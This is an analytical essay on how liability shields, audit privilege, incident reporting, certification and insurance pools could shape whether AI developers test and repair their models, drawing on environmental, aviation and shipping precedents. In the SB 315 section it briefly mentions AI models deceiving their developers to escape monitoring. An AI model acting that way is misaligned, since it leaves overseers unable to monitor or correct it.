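In the early 1990s, companies complained that environmental audits (reviews of their own compliance with pollution law) could get them penalized, as happened to Coors when it reported its ethanol emissions. The EPA responded in 1995 with its audit policy. The agency's fines have two parts. One recovers what the company saved by breaking the rules, such as the price of a filter it never installed. The other, called the gravity component, depends largely on how serious the violation was.

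Under the policy, the EPA waives the whole gravity component if a company finds a violation through a regular program of audits, and 75% of it if the company finds the violation some other way. Pfaff, Sanchirico and colleagues (2002), in *Big Field, Small Potatoes*, list the other conditions:

- The company reports the violation within 21 days of finding it, without prompting from a regulator or a plaintiff.
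- It corrects the violation within 60 days and takes steps to prevent another.
- It cooperates with the EPA.
- The violation is not part of a repeated pattern and is not one that has caused or may cause serious harm.

The company still has to give up the money it saved. It also has no legal right to the discount, because the policy only guides officials' discretion.

A similar offer would do little for the pharmacy company, which cannot afford to correct the dosing fault within the required 60 days. The company would probably fail the last condition too, since the fault could injure patients. A regulator has good reason not to forgive the most dangerous violations in advance, but those are the violations it most wants firms to look for.

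### Privilege and immunity in state law

Many states offered more protection than the EPA did, starting with Oregon in 1993. Their laws mainly use privilege and immunity. Privilege keeps a company's audit documents out of court. It doesn't cover information the company must report anyway, and a company usually loses it by failing to diligently correct violations the audit finds. Immunity removes the penalty for a violation the company reports.

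*Statutory Rewards to Environmental Self-Auditing* (Guerrero and Innes, 2008) counted 22 states with complete immunity, 20 of which also had privilege. Four more had only privilege, and another 17 had only a limited form of immunity modeled on the EPA's policy. The EPA opposed the broader laws as "secrecy and amnesty" and threatened to take away some states' authority to enforce federal pollution rules.

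Privilege and immunity both make it safer for a company to look for its own violations. But immunity also gives the company less reason to spend money on preventing them, because it expects to be forgiven. Guerrero and Innes tested which effect was larger. They compared the toxic emissions that factories reported before and after each kind of law took effect, using data on 93 industries across the 50 states from 1989 to 2003. They adjusted for nationwide trends and for lasting differences between states and industries.

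| Type of law | Estimated effect on toxic emissions | Estimated effect on government inspections |
|---|---|---|
| Privilege | −15.7% | −5% to −15% |
| Limited immunity | Lower, but not always statistically significant | −5% to −10% |
| Complete immunity | +11.7% | +7% to +17% |

A second version of the analysis, which accounted for earlier emissions, gave smaller effects in the same directions for privilege and complete immunity. Guerrero and Innes conclude that governments should protect audits and offer limited discounts, but not forgive violations completely.

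The case against complete immunity is weaker than it appears from the table. Nearly every state that adopted complete immunity also adopted privilege, so the figure of 11.7% is mostly an estimate of what immunity added to privilege. If we add the two effects, a state with both laws would have emissions about 4% lower than a state with neither. The separate estimates depend heavily on the few states that adopted only one of the laws.

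The study also relies on factories' own emissions reports. If immunity led companies to measure their pollution more honestly, reported emissions could rise even if actual pollution did not. Guerrero and Innes had no data on how many audits companies ran, so they could not check whether more auditing explained the lower emissions under privilege.

Limited immunity seemed to work best when a state offered it only to small businesses, where it cut emissions by an estimated 8.7%. Guerrero and Innes suggest that legal protection may influence small firms' decisions to audit more than larger firms' decisions. However, only two states restricted the offer to small businesses, so something else about those states could explain the result. They also found weak evidence that emissions were higher in states with strict environmental liability, which would make sense if small polluters there were escaping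 judgments they could not pay.

### Firms mostly confessed to paperwork

The EPA considered its audit policy a success because about 670 organizations had used it by October 1999, disclosing actual or potential violations at more than 2,700 facilities. Pfaff and colleagues compared cases under the policy from 1994 to 1999 with cases the EPA brought through its usual enforcement. Failures to report or keep records made up 91.5% of the violations under the policy, but 17% of those the EPA found itself.

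Reporting failures still accounted for more than 70% of cases under the policy when Pfaff and colleagues counted only one violation per case, which limits how much a single large disclosure can distort the percentages. The telephone company GTE, for example, disclosed 600 violations, of which 511 were failures to tell local authorities about batteries containing sulfuric acid.

The disclosed violations were also less serious, judging by fines. Before any discount, the average fine was $5,674 under the policy, compared with $17,800 in cases heard by the EPA's own judges and $527,236 in cases that went to federal court. Fines under the policy were usually lower even for violations of the same law.

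Pfaff and colleagues offer an explanation based on the two parts of the fine. Suppose a company already knows about a violation and would face a total fine of *F*. The gravity component is a share *x* of the fine, and the EPA has a probability *p* of discovering the violation unaided. If the company reports it and gets the full discount, it pays only the savings component, *F*(1 − *x*). If it keeps quiet, it expects to pay *pF*. It therefore gains by reporting only if

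*x* > 1 − *p*.

GTE had saved only $52,264 by not filing its reports, while the gravity component was $2.38 million, or 98% of the total. Reporting made sense if GTE thought the EPA had more than about a 2% chance of catching it. But if a factory has saved so much by not treating its waste that the savings would make up half its fine, it gains by reporting only if it thinks the EPA is more likely than not to catch it.

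This explanation fits the data, but Pfaff and colleagues could not test it properly because the EPA's records rarely separated the two components. They suggest that some companies may have reported minor violations to distract the EPA from major ones, in which case the policy could do more harm than good. The records also omit problems that companies found and fixed without telling anyone, and the policy may have led some companies to audit more and repair serious leaks in this way.

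Toffel and Short, in *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (2011), found that companies that reported their own violations and committed to policing themselves later improved their compliance and environmental performance. Regulators also shifted their attention away from these companies, which seems to have been justified. But companies chose whether to disclose, and those already planning to improve may have been more willing to do so. The study is therefore better evidence that disclosure is a sign of a careful company than that it causes companies to take more care.

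If AI regulators copied the EPA's policy, we should expect a similar pattern. Developers would readily admit to missing documentation, which costs little to correct, but a developer that had saved $12 million by leaving a serious flaw in its model would have much less reason to come forward.

### Near misses in aviation

In December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Washington's Dulles airport descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the mountain. United warned its own pilots, but TWA's pilots did not receive the warning.

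The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, created the Aviation Safety Reporting System. Since 1976, pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and other aviation workers have used it to send confidential accounts of mistakes and near misses to the space agency NASA, which has no power to punish them. NASA removes anything that could identify the author, warns the FAA and airlines about urgent hazards, and puts many of the reports in a public database. The system has received more than two million reports.

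In return, people who report get limited protection. If the FAA learns from another source that a pilot broke a rule, it can still record the violation, but it will not fine the pilot or suspend their license. To qualify, the pilot must have filed the report within 10 days and had no other violation in the previous five years. The protection doesn't cover deliberate violations, crimes or accidents.

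Flying has become much safer since 1976, but aircraft, training and air traffic control have also improved, so nobody knows how much the reports contributed. The reports have clearly revealed many hazards, such as confusing charts and runway markings.

A similar system could help small AI developers that have adapted the same base model. If the pharmacy company discovered that its base model confused two dosage units, a confidential report could prompt other developers to check their own products. But a pilot who flies at the wrong altitude usually finds out without looking for the mistake and can report it at almost no expense, while the pharmacy company would have to run the test and then pay for a repair. The aviation system also protects people only from FAA penalties, whereas the pharmacy company mainly worries about being sued.

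### Illinois considers a shield for the largest developers

American states have recently considered several ways to combine AI safety rules with legal protection. The table compares two Illinois measures with two certification schemes that Weil (2026) describes in *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*.

| Measure | What the developer must do | Protection from injury claims | Small developers |
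|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 3444 (stalled) | Publish a safety plan, follow it, and publish a summary of test results | Shield for catastrophes it did not cause intentionally or recklessly | Not covered |
| Illinois SB 315 (law) | Report serious incidents; the largest developers must also hire auditors | None | Mostly not covered |
| Connecticut Public Act 26-100 (law) | Obtain certification from a state-approved organization | Some help in court | Possibly eligible |
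| California SB 813 (failed) | Meet the standards of an accredited private organization | Shield from tort liability | Possibly eligible |

Illinois Senate Bill 3444, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act*, would apply to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations or more than $100 million of computing. It would protect them from liability for "critical harms", meaning at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion of property damage. The harm would have to involve a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or conduct that would be a crime if a person did it, carried out by a model without meaningful human intervention.

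To qualify, a developer would have to publish a plan summarizing how it tests for such harms and what it does about them, follow the plan before releasing the model, and publish a summary of the results. The developer would write its own plan, and no outside body would have to check whether the tests were any good. Alternatively, the developer could accept certain European Union safety requirements or agree to let a federal agency evaluate its models.

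The pharmacy company would get nothing from this bill. It has never trained a model on that scale, and twenty injured patients are too few to count as a critical harm.

OpenAI initially testified in favor of the bill. Quartz (2026) reported that OpenAI told Wired this approach would reduce the risk of serious harm while still letting businesses, "small and big", use the technology. Anthropic opposed the bill, calling it a "get-out-of-jail-free card". The law professor Anat Lior told Munis (2026), in *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground*, that the state of mind behind a harm usually doesn't matter when a company engages in highly dangerous activities, and that intent would be very hard to prove in a case involving AI.

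In May OpenAI told the Illinois Senate that it did not support the liability shield in SB3444. It said it had backed the bill for other reasons, including progress toward consistent national standards, and that people had mistaken its silence about the shield for approval (Miller, 2026, *It's just a bill*). On 22 May the Senate sent the bill back to its Assignments committee without a floor vote (Illinois General Assembly, 2026, *SB3444*).

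The bill would also have given developers a reason to choose undemanding tests. It would not have protected a developer that caused a critical harm recklessly, which usually means consciously ignoring a serious risk. If tests had revealed a dangerous flaw and the developer released the model anyway, victims could have used the results to show that it was reckless. A developer whose tests had missed the flaw would probably have kept its protection.

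### Illinois requires incident reports instead

Illinois did pass a different bill, SB 315, which OpenAI and Anthropic supported. Governor J.B. Pritzker signed it on 6 July 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. The Act requires developers of the most advanced models to report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of learning enough to reasonably believe one has happened. If people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury, the developer must also alert the police or another public safety authority within 24 hours.

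Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also hire an independent auditor every year from 2028. The auditor checks whether the developer meets the Act's requirements for its safety framework, the published account of how it manages catastrophic risks. The state can fine a developer up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, a law firm's summary of the Act, describes no protection from injury claims in return for complying.

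The reporting duty applies to developers that have used more than 10²⁶ operations to train a model, whatever their revenue. The Act also counts operations used to fine-tune an existing model, so there could be some doubt about whether it covers companies that adapt the largest models. But the pharmacy company would itself use only a tiny fraction of 10²⁶ operations, so the Act almost certainly doesn't apply to it.

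The Act mostly avoids punishing developers for testing. Most of the incidents it lists involve actual harm, such as a death or injury after a developer loses control of a model. The list also includes cases where a model deceives its developer to escape monitoring in a way that increases the risk of catastrophe, unless this happens in a test designed to provoke such behavior. So a developer can run that test without having to report the result as an incident. It may still have a reason not to monitor its released models closely, because the 72-hour reporting period begins only when it learns of an incident.

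The Act also exempts some of the information that developers submit from public records requests, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). This protection is narrower than audit privilege. A company worried about lawsuits would also want to know whether victims' lawyers could demand the same information in court.

### Letting developers choose who certifies them

Under the certification schemes, a private organization would judge whether a developer's work is safe. The state would decide what outcomes it wanted and license several of these organizations, which would compete for developers' business. Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, calls this approach "regulatory markets". The writer Dean Ball has proposed a version that Fathom, a nonprofit, has turned into model legislation.

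Supporters argue that lawmakers and agencies understand AI less well than the companies that build it, and that detailed government rules will soon be out of date. Private organizations could hire experts more easily and update their standards as the technology changes. Competition would give them a reason to do this well.

Connecticut will try a limited version under Public Act 26-100, which lets its consumer protection department approve up to five certifying organizations for a multiyear pilot. Certification will help a company defend itself in court but won't shield it completely. California's SB 813, which failed in 2026, would have gone further by protecting certified developers from tort liability. Weil mentions no minimum size for either scheme, so a small developer might benefit if it could pay for certification and any repairs the certifier required. The FRONTIER Act, a bill in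 Congress, would require only the largest developers to hire licensed organizations.

Weil objects that developers would choose and pay the organizations that judge them. Before the 2008 financial crisis, issuers of securities could shop around for the best credit rating, so agencies that wanted repeat business had a reason to be generous. Weil expects developers to seek out lenient certifiers in the same way. A liability shield would make this worse, because a developer would have a reason to do only what the certificate required, even if it knew of other cheap ways to reduce the risk.

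Supporters reply that the state could revoke the license of any organization that was too lenient. Weil argues that this would require the state to have enough expertise to second-guess technical judgments. A state with that expertise would have less need for private certifiers.

Underwriters Laboratories (UL) seems to contradict Weil's argument, because manufacturers pay it to test their electrical goods and people still trust its mark. Weil answers that people who buy a toaster are usually the ones it would injure, so they insist on meaningful tests. AI can injure people who never chose to use it, and their preferences don't affect what the developer earns. The pharmacy assistant falls somewhere in between. The pharmacies that buy it wouldn't take the wrong dose themselves, but they could lose customers and face lawsuits if their patients did.

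Illinois's SB 315 addresses part of this problem. It prohibits the auditor and the developer from having a financial interest in each other, and it prohibits fees that depend on the audit's result. But a developer that dislikes one year's audit can hire a different auditor the next year.

Weil would replace these certifiers with insurers. Developers would have to hire them, and the insurers would lose their own money if they misjudged the risk. But developers would shop around for insurers too, and cyber insurance shows that companies can bear a risk without examining it carefully. Weil accepts that insurers need the right rules as well as money at stake.

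### What a shield would do to the reason to test

The developer with $20 million shows why a shield's conditions matter. Without a shield, it expects to lose $0.6 million if it doesn't test and $1.4 million if it spends $0.2 million on the test and repairs any flaw it finds.

| Who gets the shield | What the developer does | Its expected cost | Society's expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | Does not test | $0.6 million | $10.0 million |
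| Developers that test | Tests, but leaves any flaw in place | $0.2 million | $10.2 million |
| Developers that test and repair | Does not test | $0.6 million | $10.0 million |

If a developer gets legal protection for testing alone, it will test but then have no financial reason to fix any flaw it finds. If it must also repair the flaw, the protection is worth nothing to it, because a repaired flaw injures nobody and leads to no lawsuits. The cost of the repair deters the developer, and the protection does not reduce that cost.

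The shield for testing alone would do the most harm at a larger company. A developer that can pay $100 million in damages currently tests and repairs, which costs society $1.4 million on average. With the shield, it too would save money by leaving the flaw in place, and society's expected cost would rise to $10.2 million. Critics of complete immunity saw the same danger in the pollution laws.

Privilege can help when the developer doesn't know how expensive a repair will be. Suppose half of the possible flaws would cost $1 million to repair and the other half $12 million. Suppose also that privilege cuts the chance of having to pay for a known flaw from 90% to 30%, the same as for an unknown one. Without privilege, testing costs the developer an average of $0.85 million, because it has to repair every flaw it finds or face near-certain ruin. With privilege, it can repair the cheap flaws and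 accept the risk of leaving the expensive ones unrepaired. Its average cost falls to $0.55 million, slightly less than the $0.6 million it expects to lose by not testing, so it runs the test.

Society's expected cost would fall from $10.0 million to $5.25 million, but the developer would leave half of the possible flaws unrepaired after finding them. If the law withdrew privilege from developers that failed to repair a flaw, as many environmental laws do, this developer would go back to not testing.

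### Who pays the victims

When a liability shield stops victims from suing, they bear the cost of their injuries unless somebody else pays. Congress limited the liability of reactor owners and vaccine makers, but it also arranged for other money to compensate victims. SB 3444 includes no such arrangement. Victims of a covered catastrophe could sue the person who misused the model, but that person might be a criminal with no money. Otherwise, they would have to rely on their own insurance and whatever help the government chose to give.

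How much victims lose under a liability shield depends on what the developer could have paid. If an uninsured developer with $20 million causes $100 million of harm, a shield deprives victims of at most $20 million, since they could never have collected the rest. If the same developer carries $100 million of liability insurance, the shield could cost victims the full $100 million. SB 3444 would protect only companies that can spend heavily on training a model, so it would block claims against some of the developers most able to pay.

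A state could require certified developers to pay into a compensation fund, or could limit their liability to the amount of insurance they must carry. Either way, victims would receive some compensation even though they had given up some of their right to sue. Neither arrangement would cover the pharmacy company's $5 million repair bill.

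## Mutual insurers and government backstops proposed for AI

If the law protects an AI developer from lawsuits, or the developer is too poor to be worth suing, compensation for its victims has to come from somewhere else. Several writers have proposed raising it from the AI industry, investors or taxpayers. Most of their schemes would cover catastrophes that the largest developers might cause. One proposal, modeled on the mutual clubs that insure most of the world's ships, could also include small companies.

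### How shipowners share large claims

A shipowner can owe damages to injured crew, the owners of lost cargo, and anyone whose property the ship hits. British shipowners formed the first mutual club for such claims in 1855, after a new law exposed them to liabilities that insurers did not want to cover (Afroze 2026, *When Algorithms Sail Without Owners*). Twelve of these protection and indemnity clubs now make up the International Group and cover about 90% of the world's ocean-going tonnage, according to Marsh's *The International Group*. Shipowners sit on each club's board, and professional managers run the club. A club can charge more or refuse cover if an owner ignores its safety requirements.

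Suppose a collision costs $500 million. The club that insures the ship pays the first $10 million, and all 12 clubs share the next $90 million based on their tonnage, premium income and loss records, according to Marsh's *The Pooling Agreement* (2025). Reinsurance that the clubs buy together covers the other $400 million, though a reinsurer that the clubs set up for themselves bears part of this. For 2026, the joint reinsurance runs up to $2.35 billion, with another $1 billion of cover above it, according to Gard's *Reinsurance arrangements for the 2026 policy year* (2025).

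If a claim exceeded even that, the clubs would bill the owners of all the ships they insure. These bills, known as overspill calls, are retrospective assessments like those in the nuclear pool, except that they depend on the ship's size, whereas owners owe the same amount for every large reactor. The clubs calculate each bill from the limit that an international convention sets on the shipowner's liability for property damage. In 2021 an owner could owe at most 2.5% of that limit for one overspill claim, according to The Swedish Club's *Rule 24 Overspill calls*. Shipowners' Club's *The overspill limit* notes that the total the clubs could raise therefore changes with the number and size of the ships they insure. Marsh put it at about $8.9 billion in 2025.

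A nuclear-style pool would not work for AI because small developers could face bills meant for large ones. Shipping mutuals avoid this problem by letting the owner of one small freighter share losses with supertanker owners without ever facing a bill meant for a supertanker. An AI pool could similarly limit each member's assessment to a percentage of its revenue.

The clubs also charge more for types of ship that produce larger claims. In 2026 the joint reinsurance costs about $0.58 per gross ton (a measure of a ship's size) for a dry cargo ship and $3.15 for a passenger ship, or about $29,000 and $157,000 a year for ships of 50,000 tons. The rate for container ships rose by 15% after the clubs reviewed each category's claims. These rates don't reward individual owners for being careful, so each club has to reward care through its own charges and inspections.

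### A pool for each industry

Afroze would create separate pools for AI in finance, human resources and health care, each including both companies that supply AI systems and companies that use them. Membership would be voluntary at first and later compulsory above a certain size, for example for employers that use AI to make more than 10,000 employment decisions a year. The pharmacy company would probably belong in the health care pool, although Afroze suggests no threshold for that industry. While membership was voluntary, the riskiest companies would gain the most from joining.

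Members would pay in advance, paying more if their systems affected more people and less if they audited those systems and had people oversee them. Victims would claim directly from the pool without having to prove fault. The twenty patients could therefore receive their full $30 million instead of at most 13 percent of it.

The pool would then try to recover the money from any member whose negligence or rule-breaking caused the harm. It could recover no more than $4 million from the pharmacy company, the same amount the patients could have won in court. Afroze says that a supplier that hid a known flaw should pay, for example. That example doesn't cover a supplier that never looked for flaws, though the pool could still find it negligent. Recovering money from members therefore gives a small developer no more reason to test than a lawsuit does.

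Two other parts of the plan would do more to encourage testing. To get basic cover, a member might have to follow written test procedures and maintain a system for reporting incidents. The pool would also provide shared testing facilities, proven audit methods and expert advice, because smaller companies often cannot assess AI risks on their own. For example, an expert who had seen dosing errors in other medical products might advise the pharmacy company to simulate patients with failing kidneys.

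However, the covered losses Afroze lists are all harms to victims, such as medical expenses and lost wages, so the company would still have to find $5 million to repair the assistant. The pool could suspend the company's cover until it made the repair, and if membership was compulsory, the company would presumably have to stop selling. Its founders would therefore have good reason to choose the mildest test the pool would accept.

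Afroze also borrows the clubs' layered coverage. Each pool would pay the first $50 million of a claim, all the pools together would share the part between $50 million and $500 million, and reinsurers would cover the rest. This works for ships because a collision is clearly one event. But suppose a faulty base model causes 100 health care developers to owe $10 million each. If that counts as one claim of $1 billion, the health care pool pays $50 million, the pools together pay $450 million, and reinsurers pay $500 million. If it counts as 100 claims, the health care pool owes the whole $1 billion because each claim is below $50 million.

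Afroze does not say whether to count several losses as one. Trout and colleagues advise insurers to consider defining in their policies when losses should be combined this way. For a pool of developers that use the same few models, that definition could matter more than the size of any layer of coverage.

### A mutual for the largest developers

*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) argues that insurance makes an industry safer, despite moral hazard, only if companies were taking too little care before they bought it and the insurer is willing and able to make them take more. Companies may take too little care because, for instance, they are judgment-proof, meaning they could not pay the damages they might owe. Trout works at AIUC, which insures and certifies AI agents, but AIUC did not fund the article.

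Trout reports that scholars agree mutuals are usually better at regulating the risks they cover than insurers owned by outside investors. Members know one another's business, put pressure on careless members, and receive the savings from fewer accidents. Nearly all the best-known cases of insurers acting like regulators involve mutuals. This is some evidence in their favor, but mutuals may also tend to form in industries where companies already understand one another's risks.

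Trout compares two laws. The first would require many developers and users of AI to carry about $100 million of cover for a wide range of harms. Trout expects insurers to compete for this business on price and wait to see what claims arrive, without spending much on prevention. The largest developers would insure themselves through captives, which are insurers they own.

The second law, which Trout prefers, would apply only to a few developers of the most advanced models. Each would need at least $2 billion of cover for specified catastrophes, such as the failure of critical infrastructure, and could not buy it from a captive insurer that covered only its parent company. Insurers told Trout that they might sell a few hundred million dollars of such cover for 6% to 10% of the limit each year, or $18 million to $30 million for $300 million of cover. Cyber insurance usually costs 0.5% of the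 limit or less each year. Catastrophe cover above about $500 million would probably be unavailable.

Trout would use that shortage to push developers into forming a mutual. If they failed to agree, the government would make insurance companies cover them jointly, at a higher price. The mutual could borrow engineers from its members to assess risks, as the nuclear industry does for its inspections.

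This plan mostly leaves out small developers. Trout sees less need for insurers to police ordinary product accidents, because customers already avoid products that hurt them. That argument is weak for a fault like the pharmacy assistant's, which customers might not notice for years. Trout does suggest that if the law also applied to smaller developers, the cover they needed could depend on how active they were.

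The law Trout rejects is closer to the one that would make the developer with $20 million run its test. In that example, the developer had to carry $100 million of cover, and its premium depended on whether it had tested. Trout objects that insurers would not bother to examine so many small customers. People in the industry told Trout that policies above about $100 million get a disproportionate share of insurers' attention. A pool of similar companies might reduce this problem, because it could develop one test for medical assistants and use it on all of them.

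In their July 2026 report, Trout and colleagues propose a mutual for the largest developers as one of several layers of funding. Ordinary insurers would pay the first part of a catastrophic loss, the mutual and catastrophe bonds would cover more of it, and the government would pay the rest. The report includes a diagram of these layers but describes the proportions as illustrative. Its 37 authors include researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic, but not all of them endorse every proposal.

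The mutual would also pay for safety research. Each developer has a reason to let the others pay for this research, since it helps competitors too, but a mutual can charge them all for it.

Trout and colleagues also discuss changes to liability law, including one that would make the rest of the industry pay for a catastrophe if the developer that caused it could not. If lawmakers applied the same rule to smaller accidents, other developers would owe at least $26 million of the $30 million due to the pharmacy company's patients. Those developers might then insist that companies like this one test their products.

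### A government layer above the industry's money

CSIS wants Congress to prepare a backstop but introduce it in stages. In its September 2026 paper, Gregory Allen proposes that the government first build a database of AI incidents, since nobody can sensibly decide how to split the losses without data on them. Insurers and developers would then pay for the first part of a catastrophe, an industry pool for the next, and the government for the rest. CSIS prefers this nuclear-style arrangement to the terrorism program, which Trout and colleagues call a straight subsidy.

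Citing Trout and colleagues' report, CSIS gives rough figures of about $500 million for the first layer and the low tens of billions for the pool. It considers the exact amounts less important than having the industry pay first. On these figures, the pharmacy patients' $30 million would fall entirely within the first layer. A federal backstop on this scale would help a small developer only if hundreds of its competitors had the same flaw and the law counted their losses as one event.

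CSIS wants Congress to define in advance what kind of failure qualifies for a government backstop, how large the total loss must be, and who decides. The drug company Merck and its insurers spent years in court over a similar question after the 2017 NotPetya cyberattack. About $1.4 billion depended on whether an exclusion for acts of war applied, and they settled in January 2024. The definition would be harder to write for AI than for nuclear power, because officials know where every reactor is, while a single base model may be used in millions of business processes.

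CSIS argues that if private insurance develops as Abraham and Sharkey expect, the backstop will never pay out and will cost nothing. But a free guarantee can be a subsidy even if it never pays out, as can the limit on reactor owners' liability. In the earlier example, free government cover was enough to make the developer with $20 million stop testing.

Trout and colleagues would have the government attach conditions to its backstop, such as premiums, better security or more disclosure. The government could also give insurers summary scores from classified tests of whether a model would help someone build a weapon. Private evaluators could not run these tests.

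Leung and colleagues judge that a government backstop could absorb the largest losses but has the weakest political prospects, because no AI disaster has yet forced governments to act. In the United States, Treasury Secretary Bessent's refusal to be the industry's "liability shield" supports their view of the political prospects.

Henson's *Government-Backed Insurance for Artificial Intelligence Technologies* also follows the nuclear law, but it deals with products in use, such as risk management tools in health care and self-driving cars. It includes a pricing model and government oversight. These products are much closer to the pharmacy assistant than the catastrophes in the other plans are. Under the nuclear law, though, reactor owners must buy the first layer of cover from private insurers, so a small AI developer in a similar scheme would need a first layer it could afford.

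China's government is already promoting insurance for AI. According to CSIS, four agencies issued 20 guidelines on insurance for science and technology in March 2026. The guidelines aim to speed up the adoption of new technology. They call for a national system of risk reserves to support specialized policies, with AI among the priority industries. They also call for trials in three regions, including the one around Beijing. CSIS mentions no requirement that insured companies test their products.

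CSIS is too confident that the reserves will protect Chinese companies from the shortage of cover that small American companies face. The AI policy it describes from PICC, China's largest property insurer, covers infringement of intellectual property and image rights, and damage to reputation, so injured patients could not claim under it.

### Charging developers before they train a model

*Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (Trout, 2024) proposes that the government insure developers directly against disasters too large for private insurers. Any developer that trained a model with more than a certain amount of computing would have to join and pay a fee for each training run. The fee would be hard to set because developers know more about the risk than the government does.

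The government would therefore survey experts, including the developers, about the chance of various disasters. It would pay them using the Bayesian Truth Serum, a method that rewards answers that turn out to be more common than people predicted. Suppose 30% of the experts say a certain disaster has more than a 1% chance of happening, but on average the experts predicted that only 15% would say so. Those 30% earn a bonus. People tend to treat their own opinion as evidence of what others think, so they expect others to underestimate how many agree with them. They can therefore expect to earn the most by answering honestly, as long as most other people do too.

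A developer would still want to understate the risk to lower its fee. Trout suggests either much larger bonuses or ignoring a developer's own answers when setting its fee. Under the second option, a developer could exaggerate the risk to raise its competitors' fees. Trout would have independent experts make up most of the respondents, which reduces this problem but also means relying less on the people who know most.

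The fees would help pay for safety research that developers chose to support. Trout recommends a formula called quadratic financing, which gives a project the square of the sum of the square roots of its contributions. If one developer gives $100,000, the project gets $100,000. If ten developers give $10,000 each, it gets $1 million, and the government pays the extra $900,000. The formula favors research that many developers find useful, such as a better way to test models.

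This program wouldn't cover the pharmacy company, which does too little training to reach the threshold. It's also unclear whether it would reward larger developers for testing. Trout criticizes the old federal nuclear fees because they depended only on a reactor's power, so an operator gained nothing by being careful. Yet the sample survey question is about the risk from any model trained with a given amount of computing. A fee based on the answers could be the same whether or not a developer had tested its model thoroughly.

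### Selling the risk to investors

Reti and Weil propose catastrophe bonds for AI in *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (AI Frontiers, 2026). Investors would put money into a separate company, which would keep it in safe assets. A developer would pay the investors a percentage of that money every year. If a specified disaster happened, some or all of the money would go toward the damages, and the investors would lose it.

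Reti and Weil assume that investors would expect to lose 2% of their money a year. To cover poorly understood risks, they would also want a return of four to six times that amount, so developers would have to pay 10% to 14% of the fund's size each year. Five large developers paying about $10 million each a year could support a fund of roughly $350 million to $500 million. They would be paying $5 to $7 for every dollar of losses they expected the fund to cover, which suggests that few would buy such protection unless the law required it.

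The annual payment would also depend on an independent index of each developer's safety, and developers would have to publish information about their risks and accept outside audits. Tying the payment to the index could reward testing, but like a premium based on test scores, it could also discourage any test the index did not require.

The bonds could pay out after a court awarded damages, but that might take years. They could pay sooner after a measurable event, such as an AI system gaining access to more than a certain amount of resources. But such a measure could miss a real disaster, leaving victims with nothing, or trigger a payment when nobody has been hurt. Leung and colleagues consider this mismatch a serious weakness.

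Investors also like catastrophe bonds because hurricanes don't usually affect the stock market. A major AI disaster probably would, so buyers could lose money on their bonds and their technology shares at the same time. Reti and Weil suggest that buyers could bet against technology shares to protect themselves.

If nobody bought the bonds at a plausible price, Reti and Weil would take it as a sign that the danger was greater than developers or regulators had assumed. Trout and colleagues doubt that the price would be so informative. Developers know far more about their models than investors do, so someone would still have to do an expensive risk assessment before selling a bond. Investors might stay away simply because they could not judge the risk. Even for cyberattacks, such bonds provide only about 0.5% of cover.

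A company of thirty people could not justify the cost of issuing its own bond. A pool might issue one on behalf of hundreds of small developers, to cover losses from a flaw in a base model they all used.

| Proposal | Who takes part | Who pays | Condition for developers | Place for a company of thirty people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Afroze: industry pools | Suppliers and users of AI | Members, in advance | Meet the pool's safety rules | Yes |
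| Trout: mutual (2025) | A few leading developers | Members, in advance | Meet the mutual's rules | Only if the law included it |
| CSIS: federal backstop | Insurers and the AI industry | Industry first, then government | Not specified | Mainly for losses shared by many firms |
| Trout: federal insurance (2024) | Developers above a computing threshold | Developers, before each training run | Take part in the survey | No |
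| AI Frontiers: catastrophe bonds | Large developers | Developers each year, investors after a disaster | Accept audits and disclose risks | Only through a pool |

### Whether insurers would make developers safer

Supporters of these plans expect insurers to make developers more careful. Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, are the main skeptics. They found that cyber insurers did little to make their customers more secure and routinely reimbursed companies that paid ransoms to hackers, which arguably helped finance more attacks. They expect insurers to have great difficulty telling safer AI developers from more dangerous ones. They would rather have regulators require companies to report AI incidents in a standard form than wait for insurers to collect the data.

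In the 2025 article, Trout replies that an insurer can require a precaution even if it cannot calculate the precaution's value. Cyber insurers, for instance, have refused to cover companies that let staff log in with only a password. An insurer could likewise refuse to cover an AI medical assistant until its developer had tested it on simulated patients with various illnesses.

Trout adds that even a crude premium, based on a company's size and industry, would discourage developers from releasing risky products too widely. It may, but it would not give the pharmacy company a reason to test, because testing would not change the company's size or industry.

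Another reply is that competition discourages cyber insurers from paying to make their customers safer, because a rival can then offer those customers a lower price and take the benefit. A mutual that insured the whole industry would have no such rivals. American Nuclear Insurers, the only seller of the liability cover that reactor owners must buy, employs nuclear engineers and regularly inspects plants.

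Trout also points out that under a negligence rule, a single insurer covering a whole industry can reduce claims by keeping everyone's standards low, because courts usually judge a company by comparing it with the rest of its industry. The insurer would make the worst members catch up but might resist a better test that made members who didn't use it look careless. Trout therefore thinks strict liability would work better with a mutual than negligence would.

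Trout draws partly on cyber insurance to argue that insurers can handle new dangers. The NotPetya attack cost insurers about $3 billion in 2017, but claims that year came to only 32.4% of American cyber premiums, so insurers had charged enough in total. Trout accepts that this does little to show whether they charged each customer the right price, which Schwarcz and Wolff doubt.

The people who propose these schemes may also benefit from them. For example, an employee of the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) wrote a reply to Schwarcz and Wolff on the Institute for Law & AI's blog, though the employee does ask whether insurers will reduce harm or merely help their customers avoid liability.

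### Too few members, or members too much alike

A mutual for the leading developers might have only five members, whereas the nuclear pool divides its losses among 95 reactors. If one developer caused a $2 billion loss and all five shared it equally, each would owe $400 million. They could instead build up a fund in advance. If each paid $150 million a year, the fund would reach $2 billion in less than three years. At the $10 million a year that Reti and Weil think a developer might pay, it would take 40 years.

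Small developers could insure themselves as a group. Leung and colleagues think the most likely private solution is for companies with similar AI risks to form their own insurer, pay routine losses themselves and buy reinsurance for larger ones. Similar companies can also write sensible rules for one another. For example, a group of medical chatbot developers would know that kidney patients need special attention, but a group that also included developers of hiring software might not.

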